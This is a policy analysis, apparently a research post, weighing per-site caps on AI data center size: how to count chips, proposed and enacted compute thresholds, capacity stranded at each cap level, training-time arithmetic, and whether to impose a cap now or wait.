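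Counting by owner would split the compute of a tenant that rents from two neighboring owners. If OpenAI took over Microsoft's new buildings at Abilene, it would have 2.5 million H100e on one street, but they would count as two facilities. Counting by tenant would solve this, but tenants such as Anthropic can leave within months, so a facility defined by its tenant could double in size or disappear just as quickly. One owner can also have several tenants. SpaceXAI rents about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and 2 to Anthropic, has signed up Google for about 110,000, and rents others at Colossus 2 to the startup Reflection AI. Epoch AI notes that the arrangement between an AI company and its cloud provider is often secret.

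Counting by network would best reflect how the chips are used, but it depends on facts that only the owner knows. A regulator could address this by presuming that nearby buildings with the same owner or main user are connected, unless the company shows that they aren't.

The most workable rule is probably a combination that starts by counting all the chips one owner has in a metropolitan area. The regulator would add another owner's nearby chips only if the same company used both sets or a high-capacity network joined them. For the cases above, this gives 1,481,000 H100e at Abilene, 1,751,000 in Memphis, 770,000 in New Albany and 639,000 around Omaha, with Lincoln counted separately. Crusoe's two customers would each be responsible for their own chips. They would also have to keep reporting any connection between the two campuses, because neighbors on the same street could lay a cable long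 after the baseline date.

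## Numerical limits that have been proposed or enacted

A cap needs a number as well as a boundary rule for which chips to count together. Governments and researchers have published many numbers, but most of them limit something other than the size of a site. Some cap the computing used in one training run. Under monitoring thresholds, a cluster's owner must report it or admit inspectors but can still expand it. Construction freezes stop new building but don't affect running sites, and export quotas limit what a whole country may import. Of the limits below, only a Dutch one of 70 MW currently bans large sites. Nobody appears to have published a per-site ceiling near the size of today's largest campuses.

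### The MIRI draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could train existing models further, but only with up to 10^23 FLOP. This limit is meant to prevent large modifications, since many of those models are already public and cannot be recalled.

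Under the treaty, any cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents (H100e) would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. This is a monitoring threshold, and a declared facility could hold any number of chips. The treaty would favor large sites, because it directs countries to concentrate their chips in few enough places to monitor. A cap on facility size would instead encourage owners to spread their chips across more sites.

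Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. One standard Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell chips has the computing power of about 180 H100s, about 11 times the 16-H100 limit.

The training limits are deliberately below the frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the treaty would prohibit new training runs of either size. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much computing it takes to train a dangerous system, and that regulators can test a model's abilities only after it is trained, which may be too late. It also allows for a delay of one or two years before a treaty takes effect, during which better algorithms would make a 10^24 FLOP model more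 capable than one trained today. The lower limit, 10^22 FLOP, is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly to fit these training limits and partly because very few individuals own that many. They also wanted a number that inspectors could enforce, but MIRI concedes that 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. Scher and colleagues consider sites with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

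No government has adopted the treaty, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for it does not exist. They call their numbers a best guess. In an emergency, the treaty's technical body could immediately change the cluster threshold for up to 30 days. The US and China would both have to agree to keep the change for longer. MIRI's May 2026 summary keeps the original figures.

### How a cluster size follows from a training limit

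The 16-chip threshold comes from a short calculation that works for any training limit:

H100e = training limit / (1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s × utilization × time)

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Scher and colleagues assume 50%, which they call realistic but optimistic, so 16 H100s perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second:

10^22 / (1.58 × 10^16) = 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

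10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16) = 63.2 million seconds, or 2 years

An undeclared cluster just under the threshold could therefore pass the monitoring limit in a week but would need two years to reach the banned amount. The time needed to reach the banned amount is a policy choice, and it should be longer than a hidden project could plausibly run unnoticed or than its owner would be willing to wait. The table gives the cluster size, in H100e, that reaches each limit in a given time at 50% utilization.

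| Training limit | In 3 months | In 1 year | In 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 128 | 32 | 16 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,280 | 320 | 160 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12,800 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 128,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 |

At the same utilization, Colossus 2 would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 11 minutes and 10^27 in eight days. In three months it could perform about 1.15 × 10^28 FLOP. So a facility cap at the size of Colossus 2 could not by itself enforce any of these training limits. Inspectors would still have to check what the chips inside were computing.

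### Other proposals to limit or monitor AI development

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, suggested an even lower threshold, with monitoring for clusters of more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. If those are H100s, a cluster of eight would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The treaty draft on the book's website, in *Chip Consolidation*, sets the threshold at 16 H100e, the same as the longer MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues mention that it could later be revised to eight. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so eight have the capacity of 24 to 80 ordinary machines.

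The 10^24 FLOP limit predates the MIRI draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), a draft treaty with no signatories, proposed it as a "moratorium threshold" above which countries would ban both development and use. Above 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they were following safety rules. The two 10^24 limits differ slightly because this treaty counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while the MIRI draft counts in 16-bit equivalents or in the format used, whichever is higher. Governments would also report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware", but the treaty gives no number for "large".

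The campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Its executive summary sets out three phases of new institutions and contains no numerical limit. A ControlAI briefing for governments proposes that national regulators oversee models above "certain compute thresholds" but gives no figure.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes much higher limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) and applies them to AI models instead of sites. The chapter *How to not build AGI* suggests a cap of 10^27 FLOP on all the computing that goes into a model's output, including its training, and a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on how fast a model runs. The first cap was larger than any training run when he wrote, so it would have allowed every existing model to continue. He wants the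 caps as a "hard backstop" against runaway superintelligence, with liability law and licensing to deal with weaker systems.

To close some loopholes, the accounting rules in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* count the computing that produced any AI-written training data. If a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, the large model's training counts too. Another provision is closer to a limit on sites. It would require chips in a fast-linked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s to receive regular permission from a remote authority to keep working. Aguirre equates this threshold to about 1,000 H100s, which fits their speed at 16-bit precision. At 8-bit precision, about 500 H100s would reach it.

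The running limit applies to each model, so it does little to restrict the size of a site. Colossus 2 could run 29 separate models at 10^20 FLOP/s each without exceeding the limit. None of Aguirre's limits has become law.

### Government thresholds and construction freezes

President Biden's 2023 executive order set the first compute threshold to take effect, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Companies had to report any cluster that met the order's networking test and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,500 H100e at 8-bit precision. They also had to report training runs above 10^26 operations. A cluster exactly at the threshold could complete such a run in 23 days at 50% utilization.

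The order let companies build clusters of any size, as long as they told the government each cluster's location and computing power. It is no longer in force, but its threshold still appears in policy proposals. In *Advanced AI technical state of play*, Juijn recommends that governments track clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s with networking over 100 Gbit/s, the same figures the order used.

S. 4214, the U.S. Senate bill for a data center moratorium, would stop anyone from building or upgrading data centers that meet either of two definitions. The first covers sites with a maximum capacity or peak load above 20 MW that also have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack. Current AI racks far exceed 20 kilowatts, so the rack and cooling condition excludes mainly data centers for other work. The second definition covers a site of any size if its owner uses it to develop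 or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. The 20 MW figure is therefore not a cap, since the bill could block a new 10 MW site while allowing an existing 1,700 MW site to keep running without upgrades.

The bill gives no reason for choosing 20 MW. It would halt construction until Congress has passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, let communities reject data centers, and prevent new sites from raising electricity bills or harming the environment. Even then, the moratorium would end only if one of these laws expressly ended it. Most of these conditions are unrelated to a site's size, and Congress could meet them all and leave gigawatt campuses legal. The bill went to the Commerce Committee and has not become law.

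Maine's legislature also chose 20 MW in April 2026, when it passed a halt on new data centers of that size or larger until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. The federal government has used a size threshold to decide which projects to help. President Trump's July 2025 order to speed up federal permits applies to data centers that need more than 100 MW of new load.

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contains no limit in megawatts, chips or operations. It defines superintelligence by what a system can do, such as matching human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or planning and carrying out the overthrow of the US government. Advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had rules in place. A company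 that broke the ban would face dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The act has not become law either. If it did, the new agency might well need hardware thresholds to find violations, since inspectors could not use a definition based on abilities to decide which buildings to visit.

Since January 2024, Dutch planning rules have banned new "hyperscale" data centers, defined as those that cover more than 10 hectares and have a grid connection of 70 MW or more. The government first imposed a temporary halt in 2022, after a dispute over a campus that Meta planned in Zeewolde. It argued that such sites take up a disproportionate share of the country's land and renewable electricity, and AI safety played no part in the decision.

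The Dutch rule bans only sites that exceed both limits, so a developer could in principle exceed the power limit by building on a smaller plot. The rule also exempts two areas in the north of the country where hyperscale sites already existed. The Dutch government thus made allowance for existing development by exempting locations rather than listing individual sites.

### The country quotas of the diffusion rule

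In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule on the export of AI chips, known as the "diffusion rule". It gave 18 close allies almost unlimited access and set quotas for most other countries, each of which could import 790 million units of "total processing performance" through 2027. This unit is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a rating of about 15,840, so the quota was equal to about 50,000 H100s. A country could double its quota by signing an agreement with the United States. Separately, a company that met strict security conditions could install the equivalent of up to 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027.

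CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's aim as reducing the surplus of chips that could reach China, since officials could not police every buyer. The rule was also meant to keep the middle group of countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it put at 10^26 FLOP. The quota limited each country's total chips but not how many it could put in one place. It fits the second aim poorly if a country puts them all together, because 50,000 H100e can perform 10^26 FLOP in 23 days.

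The Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. Under later export policy, buyers who cannot import chips can rent them over the cloud, a gap that would have weakened the quotas too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls renting a "path of least resistance" for these buyers.

### The numbers compared with Colossus 2

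The table gives each number in H100e and in megawatts of facility power, converted at Colossus 2's ratio of about 850 H100e per megawatt. An asterisk marks limits on a training run, for which the table shows the cluster that would reach the limit in three months at 50% utilization. The conversion treats the eight GPUs as H100s.

| Text | Number | What it does | H100e | MW | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
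| Yudkowsky and Soares | 8 GPUs | Monitoring | 8 | 0.01 | Proposal |
| MIRI draft treaty | 16 H100e | Monitoring | 16 | 0.02 | Proposal |
| MIRI; Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 FLOP | Training ceiling | 128* | 0.15* | Proposals |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s per cluster | Monitoring | 500 | 0.6 | Proposal |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Reporting of training runs | 12,800* | 15* | Revoked 2025 |
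| S. 4214 | 20 MW | Construction freeze | 17,000 | 20 | Bill |
| Maine bill | 20 MW | Construction freeze | 17,000 | 20 | Vetoed 2026 |
| Diffusion rule | 790 million units per country | Export quota | 50,000 | 59 | Rescinded 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations/s | Reporting of clusters | 50,500 | 59 | Revoked 2025 |
| Aguirre | 10^20 FLOP/s per model | Running ceiling | 50,500 | 59 | Proposal |
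| Dutch planning rule | 70 MW and 10 hectares | Ban on new sites | 60,000 | 70 | In force |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Training ceiling | 128,000* | 150* | Proposal |
| Diffusion rule | 320,000 H100e per company in a country | Export quota | 320,000 | 380 | Rescinded 2025 |
| Colossus 2 | – | – | 1,475,000 | 1,740 | Operating |

A site using the less efficient H100s of the original Colossus 1, with the same overhead, would have reached the executive order's threshold at nearly 100 MW instead of 59 MW.

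The largest number in the table, the diffusion rule's company quota, is 22% of Colossus 2, and it would have applied to all of a company's sites in a country combined. The Dutch limit is about 4% of Colossus 2. There seems to be no published limit on a single site between the Dutch limit and the size of the gigawatt campuses.

One likely reason proposed ceilings sit below the present frontier is that their drafters mostly want to stop AI from becoming more capable, and a limit at the frontier would allow another generation of training. Governments that want the industry to grow have preferred reporting rules, which don't prevent construction, whatever their threshold. A cap around 1 GW would instead keep the largest sites at roughly their current size. Its drafters would have to justify the number themselves, because none of the existing rationales leads to it.

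### Objections to very low numbers

The first difficulty with a threshold like 16 H100e is enforcement. If inspectors can't find clusters that small, only honest owners will declare theirs. Scher and colleagues would rely on sales records, whistleblowers and interviews with technicians as well as satellites. They also argue that a hidden cluster can do only limited damage because it trains slowly. That is a fair argument for one cluster of 16 chips, but a project that hid 1,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than two weeks, and they say it is unclear whether inspectors would find a site of that size.

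Another objection is that the 16-H100 threshold is far stricter than the danger requires. The largest training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10^26 FLOP and caused no catastrophe. 16 H100s would need about a thousand years to match them, and a hidden cluster of 64 would still need centuries. MIRI's case for 16 depends on its lower training limit of 10^24 FLOP, which 16 H100s would take two years to reach and 64 would reach in six months. Someone who thinks 10^26 FLOP is safe would have no reason to set the threshold below about 1,600 H100s.

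Better algorithms strengthen MIRI's argument. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a threshold of 16 H100e would have to drop to about five after one year and two after the next to keep the same effect, and it would eventually cover ordinary computers. They therefore propose banning research into better training methods, though they admit that such a ban is controversial and normally a bad idea.

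Low limits also give up useful technology. MIRI accepts that a limit set too low "would leave a huge amount of value on the table". Its proposed treaty would let people keep using existing models and would allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. This would preserve most of what AI can do when the treaty begins, but people would lose the gains they expect from later general models. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is.

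### Objections to high numbers

A high ceiling could come too late, because a system trained with 10^27 FLOP, which the limit would allow, might turn out to be dangerous. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. Aguirre partly agrees, writing that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. He would use liability and licensing for those systems, and would let an international agency lower the ceiling later. The agency would then have to act before a dangerous model existed, and MIRI thinks nobody can judge when that will be.

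Algorithmic progress also affects high limits. If the threefold yearly gain continued, then three years from now a site capped at the size of Colossus 2 could do what would take 40 million H100e with today's methods. The cap would slow growth in AI capabilities without stopping it, so its drafters would need to plan to lower it. A commenter on *A Narrow Path* said the plan's main weakness is that regulating large data centers does not easily block better algorithms.

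Ease of enforcement is a strong argument for a high limit. Few companies own sites anywhere near a gigawatt, and such sites are hard to hide. MIRI notes that 100,000 chips are much more noticeable than 1,000, although it gave this little weight in choosing its thresholds. Aguirre also values a rule that would put requirements on only a few major companies. Enforcement is easier still when the cap applies to facilities, because an inspector can count chips or measure power without learning what the owner is training. Enforcing a training limit at any level requires access to much more sensitive information.

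## What different cap levels would catch, now and after a delay

A cap of 20 MW of IT power per site would force cuts at nearly every AI data center that Epoch AI tracks. A cap at the current size of Colossus 2, the largest site today, would require no cuts now, but on current construction schedules four sites will exceed that size by mid-2028.

### Five levels and the sites above them

The table uses Epoch AI's site-by-site schedule for 86 sites from September 2026, with November figures for the five largest. "Excess" is the capacity above the cap, summed over all sites that exceed it. The capital value is the excess multiplied by Epoch AI's flat rate of $38 billion per GW.

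| Cap (IT power) | Sites above, end of 2026 | Excess | Capital value | Sites above, mid-2028 | Excess | Capital value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 77 | 14.7 GW | $560 billion | 81 | 28.1 GW | $1,070 billion |
| 100 MW | 54 | 9.3 GW | $350 billion | 65 | 22.2 GW | $840 billion |
| 500 MW | 5 | 1.9 GW | $73 billion | 15 | 9.2 GW | $350 billion |
| 1,000 MW | 2 | 0.3 GW | $11 billion | 6 | 3.5 GW | $130 billion |
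| 1,246 MW (Colossus 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.4 GW | $90 billion |

Owners would lose less than the full capital value, because about two thirds of it is servers and networking, which they could move to smaller sites.

On this schedule, the 86 sites have about 16.3 GW at the end of 2026 and 29.8 GW in mid-2028. Globaia (2026), which republishes the same September data month by month, shows 17.9 GW in December 2026 and 34.1 GW in July 2028. These totals are higher because Globaia adds each expansion gradually during construction, while the table includes it only once it opens.

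The counts for the highest cap levels are sensitive to small errors. In mid-2028, Google's likely site at Goodnight, Texas, would exceed a 1,000 MW cap by 6 MW, Stargate UAE would be exactly at it, and Stargate Shackelford would be 20 MW below. Epoch AI's estimates are often wrong by much more than these margins. If every opening were delayed by six months, the mid-2028 counts for the three highest levels would fall from 15, 6 and 4 sites to 11, 4 and 1.

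At the lower cap levels, the larger problem is missing sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, and it generally includes a site only if it will have about 100 MW when finished. By November 30 the database had grown to 99 sites with 15.7 GW. If the same 46% applied to power, about 18 GW would be missing. That would be 180 more sites if each had 100 MW, or 360 if each had 50 MW. The 77 sites above 20 MW are therefore a minimum, and the true number could well be several hundred. An unlisted site above 500 MW is much less likely, at least in the United States.

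### Roll back, freeze or stop growth

The two lowest caps would force the industry back to smaller sites. At 20 MW, owners would have to switch off or move 90% of the tracked capacity, and the largest legal site would draw about as much power as the cluster that trained GPT-4. At 100 MW, they would have to switch off or move 57%, and the largest legal site would be somewhat smaller than Colossus 1 was when it opened in September 2024.

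A 500 MW cap would force five sites to shrink and keep the next few from expanding past the cap. SpaceXAI would have to cut Colossus 2 by 60%, and Microsoft would have to cut Fairwater Atlanta by about a fifth. The QTS campus in Cedar Rapids could open with 448 MW as scheduled but could not expand to its planned 1,133 MW. No site passed 500 MW until December 2025, so the cap would undo about a year of growth at the largest sites.

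A 1,000 MW cap would remove little existing capacity. Colossus 2 would lose a fifth of its capacity, and New Carlisle would lose less than 4%, which is well within the error of the estimate. The cap would be close to a freeze for these two sites, while the others could keep growing until they reached it. The tracked total could still grow from about 16 GW to 26 GW by mid-2028, and owners could build some of the 3.5 GW that the cap rules out on new land.

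A cap at the present size of Colossus 2, the largest campus today, would only stop growth beyond that size. It would prevent Fairwater Wisconsin, New Carlisle, Hyperion and Colossus 2 from reaching their planned sizes, but every other owner could still build a campus as large as Colossus 2 is now.

### Why a gigawatt cap would allow most of today's training runs

The time a site needs for a training run is the run's total operations divided by the operations the site actually performs per second. At 40% utilization, Colossus 2's 1,475,000 H100e perform about 1.17 × 10^21 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations takes 24 hours. A site with 50,000 H100e, about a thirtieth of the size, needs 29 days. The next table shows the same calculation for each cap level, assuming the site has chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 and uses all of them for one run.

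| Cap | H100e | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 24,000 | 62 days | 1.7 years | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 100 MW | 118,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 7.3 × 10^26 |
| 500 MW | 590,000 | 2.5 days | 25 days | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 1,000 MW | 1,180,000 | 30 hours | 12 days | 7.3 × 10^27 |
| 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 24 hours | 10 days | 9.1 × 10^27 |

Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage where a model practices tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Some of these models were at the frontier when they came out.

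Neither a cap near a gigawatt nor a 100 MW cap would have prevented any of these models. Even a 20 MW site could have trained most of them in about two months.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are probably exceptions that used more. He guesses that the company's next, larger model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. Colossus 2 could perform that many in 15 days, or 30 days if Anthropic trains in 16-bit numbers, as Nesov assumes. Under a 1,000 MW cap the run would take 19 days, or 37 in 16-bit, which no developer would find prohibitive. At 100 MW it would take at least six months and possibly a year. If Nesov is roughly right, a cap would have to be closer to 100 MW than to 1,000 MW to hinder the next generation of models.

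A gigawatt cap would start to limit single training runs at around 7 × 10^27 operations, about 15 times the largest runs of 2025. Keeping runs well below that size would require a limit on the runs themselves.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks even limits on training runs miss too much. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he attributes many recent gains to better algorithms and wants rules that also consider a model's abilities and how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic called 10^26 operations a starting point for regulation when it supported California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25.

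### What a very large site is still useful for

Final training runs seem to account for a small part of AI companies' spending on computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A training run of 10^26 operations would take a full day of Colossus 2 and cost very roughly $75 million at the rent Anthropic pays for chips at the two Colossus sites. That is less than 1% of the quarter's spending.

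The rest goes to experiments, failed runs, reinforcement learning and serving customers, in proportions that outsiders mostly don't know. Anthropic has begun to publish some figures on this. Its paper *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures, including how a company allocates its compute.

A large site's main advantage for experiments is speed, which matters because researchers often need the result of one test before they can design the next. A test of 10^26 operations takes a day at Colossus 2 and 12 days at a 100 MW site, so a team running such tests one after another could finish about 90 in a quarter at Colossus 2 and seven at the smaller site. Few experiments are anywhere near that large, however, and ten teams with a 100 MW site each could together run nearly as many tests as one team with a gigawatt site. A per-site cap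 would slow research that depends on a sequence of large experiments, but would have much less effect on small experiments run in parallel.

The case for a cap is weaker for reinforcement learning. In much of this stage, many copies of a model attempt tasks separately, and a developer can spread that work over several sites more easily than the first stage of training. If Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, most of its 2026 models didn't need a gigawatt site for that stage.

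Running AI agents is the use that depends most on total computing power and least on location. A model needs about two operations per active parameter to produce a token, which is roughly a short word. Nesov guesses that one of Anthropic's Opus models has 450 billion active parameters. If Colossus 2 ran that model at 10% of peak speed, it could produce about 320 million tokens a second, enough for 6 million agents writing 50 tokens a second each. The 10% and the 50 are assumptions, and the number of agents is proportional to the first and inversely proportional to the second. Under the same assumptions, a 100 MW data center could run about half a million agents.

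Half a million AI researchers at one site may already be more than a regulator wants, and the owner could run another half million elsewhere. If the main worry is fast AI-driven research, the limit should apply to a company's total compute, which per-site caps are poorly suited to control. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and that less than a quarter of them served OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Four 1,000 MW sites with Colossus 2's chips could have held those three companies' entire share.

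In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would instead limit the computing that companies use to improve AI, wherever the chips are. Their definition counts doubtful cases as capabilities work, because companies would have a reason to label such work as something else. This limit addresses the worry about automated research more directly than a site cap does. But it requires someone to judge what each large job inside a company is for, while a site cap requires only a count of chips or a measurement of power.

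### What a year of delay adds

At the rates since 2024, each year multiplies the record for power at one site by 2.3 and the record for compute by 3.3. Starting from Colossus 2 at the end of November 2026:

1,246 MW × 2.3 = about 2,900 MW

1,475,000 H100e × 3.3 = about 4.9 million H100e

A cap set "at the size of the largest site" would allow more than three times as much computing if it were agreed a year from now as it would if agreed today. The difference in power alone represents about $62 billion of investment at a single site.

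The tracked projects suggest that the first year of delay will have a smaller effect than this, because Colossus 2 is due to grow only to 1,531 MW and to keep the power record until January 2028. The compute record would rise in the meantime to about 2.25 million H100e, about 50% more than today. The next table gives the capital value of the excess at three dates.

| Cap | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Mid-2028 |
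|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | $73 billion | $160 billion | $350 billion |
| 1,000 MW | $11 billion | $27 billion | $130 billion |
| 1,246 MW | 0 | $11 billion | $90 billion |

For the two highest caps, most of the increase comes in the first half of 2028, when Hyperion, New Carlisle and Fairwater Wisconsin are due to pass Colossus 2. A government still could not safely wait until late 2027, because the table counts capacity when it opens, and owners pay for buildings, power plants and chips months or years earlier. By December 2027 Meta will have spent most of the money for the first phase of Hyperion, though the table still lists no capacity there.

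Delay also adds companies with a reason to oppose the cap. Today only SpaceXAI and Amazon own sites above 1,000 MW. By mid-2028 Microsoft, Meta and probably Google would join them. The number of companies that own sites above 500 MW would rise from five to eight, including the first in China and the first in the United Arab Emirates. AI companies that rent space at the new sites and have planned their products around them would also have a reason to object, because a company that loses a site on short notice has to find the same capacity elsewhere or serve fewer customers.

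### How a fixed cap loosens

A cap in megawatts allows more computing each time chips improve. A 1,000 MW site with Colossus 2's chips would have 1.18 million H100e. The same site would have about 2.5 million with the chips planned for Hyperion in January 2028, and 2.9 million with those planned for Stargate New Mexico at the end of that year. With the New Mexico chips, an owner could match today's Colossus 2 using about 505 MW.

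The 2028 figures could turn out too high because the planned sites are assumed to use a generation of Nvidia chips that is not yet in wide use. But the database as a whole shows clear growth. In Globaia's version, tracked power rises 1.9-fold and tracked compute 2.7-fold between December 2026 and July 2028.

A cap in H100e removes this problem, but better algorithms and training data still reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates this with a curve of ability against training compute. An improvement shifts the curve, so a developer can reach the old level with less compute or a higher level with the same amount. "Effective compute" is the amount of compute the older methods would have needed to reach the same level.

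Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, effective compute at the largest site would triple each year under a fixed compute cap. Under a fixed power cap it would grow about fourfold a year (1.34 × 3), because chips' performance per watt has also improved about 1.34-fold a year. With no cap it would grow about tenfold a year (3.3 × 3), since the site's physical compute would grow about 3.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, a fixed compute cap would remove about half of the uncapped growth and a fixed power cap about 40%.

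The threefold rate is uncertain in both directions. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post, suggests a much higher figure. One critic objects that this result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used an unusual amount of computing for the ability they got. Later models could match them with much less computing, which makes progress look faster than it was among efficient developers. Without those models, the critic expects an estimate close to earlier ones.

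A cap might also slow improvements in algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments showing that some improvements help more at larger scale. Replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of about 6 at 10^15 operations and 28 at 10^17. The extrapolated factor is about 91 at the scale of the first transformers in 2017. If much of the measured progress in algorithms is of this kind, it would have been smaller without the growth in computing.

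This supports a low cap more than a high one. Under a gigawatt cap, developers could still train models with 10^27 operations or more, so they could keep using methods that help only at large scale. A 20 MW cap would make it hard even to test such methods.

The cap would have to fall each year to hold effective compute at today's level. In the table, the caps start at the level of Colossus 2, and each year a compute cap falls to a third of its previous level and a power cap to a quarter.

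| | Compute cap | Power cap |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,475,000 H100e | 1,246 MW |
| After 1 year | 490,000 H100e | 310 MW |
| After 2 years | 164,000 H100e | 77 MW |
| After 3 years | 55,000 H100e | 19 MW |

On these assumptions, a cap that started at the size of the world's largest site and fell just enough to hold effective compute constant would be down to 19 MW after three years, at the end of 2029. A 20 MW limit would then allow about as much effective compute as the largest site had at the start, though such a limit sounds extreme today.

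### Waiting for better evidence

The main reason to wait is that nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system needs. If it needs far more than any site will have this decade, an early cap would give up useful services and research for nothing. Important evidence can also arrive late, as Anthropic's disclosure did. If a cap had been drafted in November on the belief that frontier models need enormous training runs, it would have misjudged what it could prevent.

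But evidence may not improve with time. The evaluation group METR reported in November that models' abilities in AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). If tests stop being useful faster than evaluators can replace them, a government that waits two years may know less about the newest models then than it knows about today's models now.

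The other argument for waiting, that it avoids needless loss, can be put in numbers. Suppose a government can impose a cap now, or wait until mid-2028 and impose the same cap only if it proves necessary. Acting now strands today's excess for certain. Waiting strands the larger 2028 excess, but only with some probability. Waiting is therefore cheaper on average if that probability is below the ratio of the two amounts:

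| Cap | Waiting strands less capital if the chance of needing the cap is below |
|---|---|
| 20 MW | 52% |
| 100 MW | 42% |
| 500 MW | 21% |
| 1,000 MW | 8% |
| 1,246 MW | 0% |

Someone who sees at most a 50% chance that a 20 MW cap will be needed can reasonably prefer to wait on these grounds. They are a weak reason to delay a cap of 1,000 MW or more, because imposing one now would strand almost no investment.

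The calculation leaves out two things that could outweigh everything in it. One favors waiting: an early cap gives up whatever the blocked sites would have been worth beyond their cost. The other favors acting early, because waiting exposes everyone to about 18 more months of whatever danger the cap was meant to reduce. For people who take that danger seriously, this will outweigh the other considerations.

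### Acting early or announcing a falling schedule

Scher and colleagues argue that the longer an agreement is delayed, the more likely AI is to speed up its own development, chips are to spread to more places, and more companies are to learn to make them. Any of these would make monitoring harder. The spread of chips is the most serious for a facility cap, because people hiding a project would look for many small sites, which a cap on large ones wouldn't cover.

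backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure makes this worse, because agreements that depend on verifying compute assume that frontier training needs clusters too large to hide. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. He estimates that a model like the first version of Fable would still need about 10^26 operations with the newest methods. A 20 MW site could do that in two months, and inspectors might find such a site, though not easily. This supports early monitoring of small sites more than an early cap on large ones.

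As a compromise, the cap could start at the size of today's largest site, so that no existing site exceeds it, and fall on announced dates. Owners would then know before breaking ground how large a site they could still use in three or four years. They would also have less reason to rush a large site into operation before the cap takes effect, since they would soon have to shrink it.

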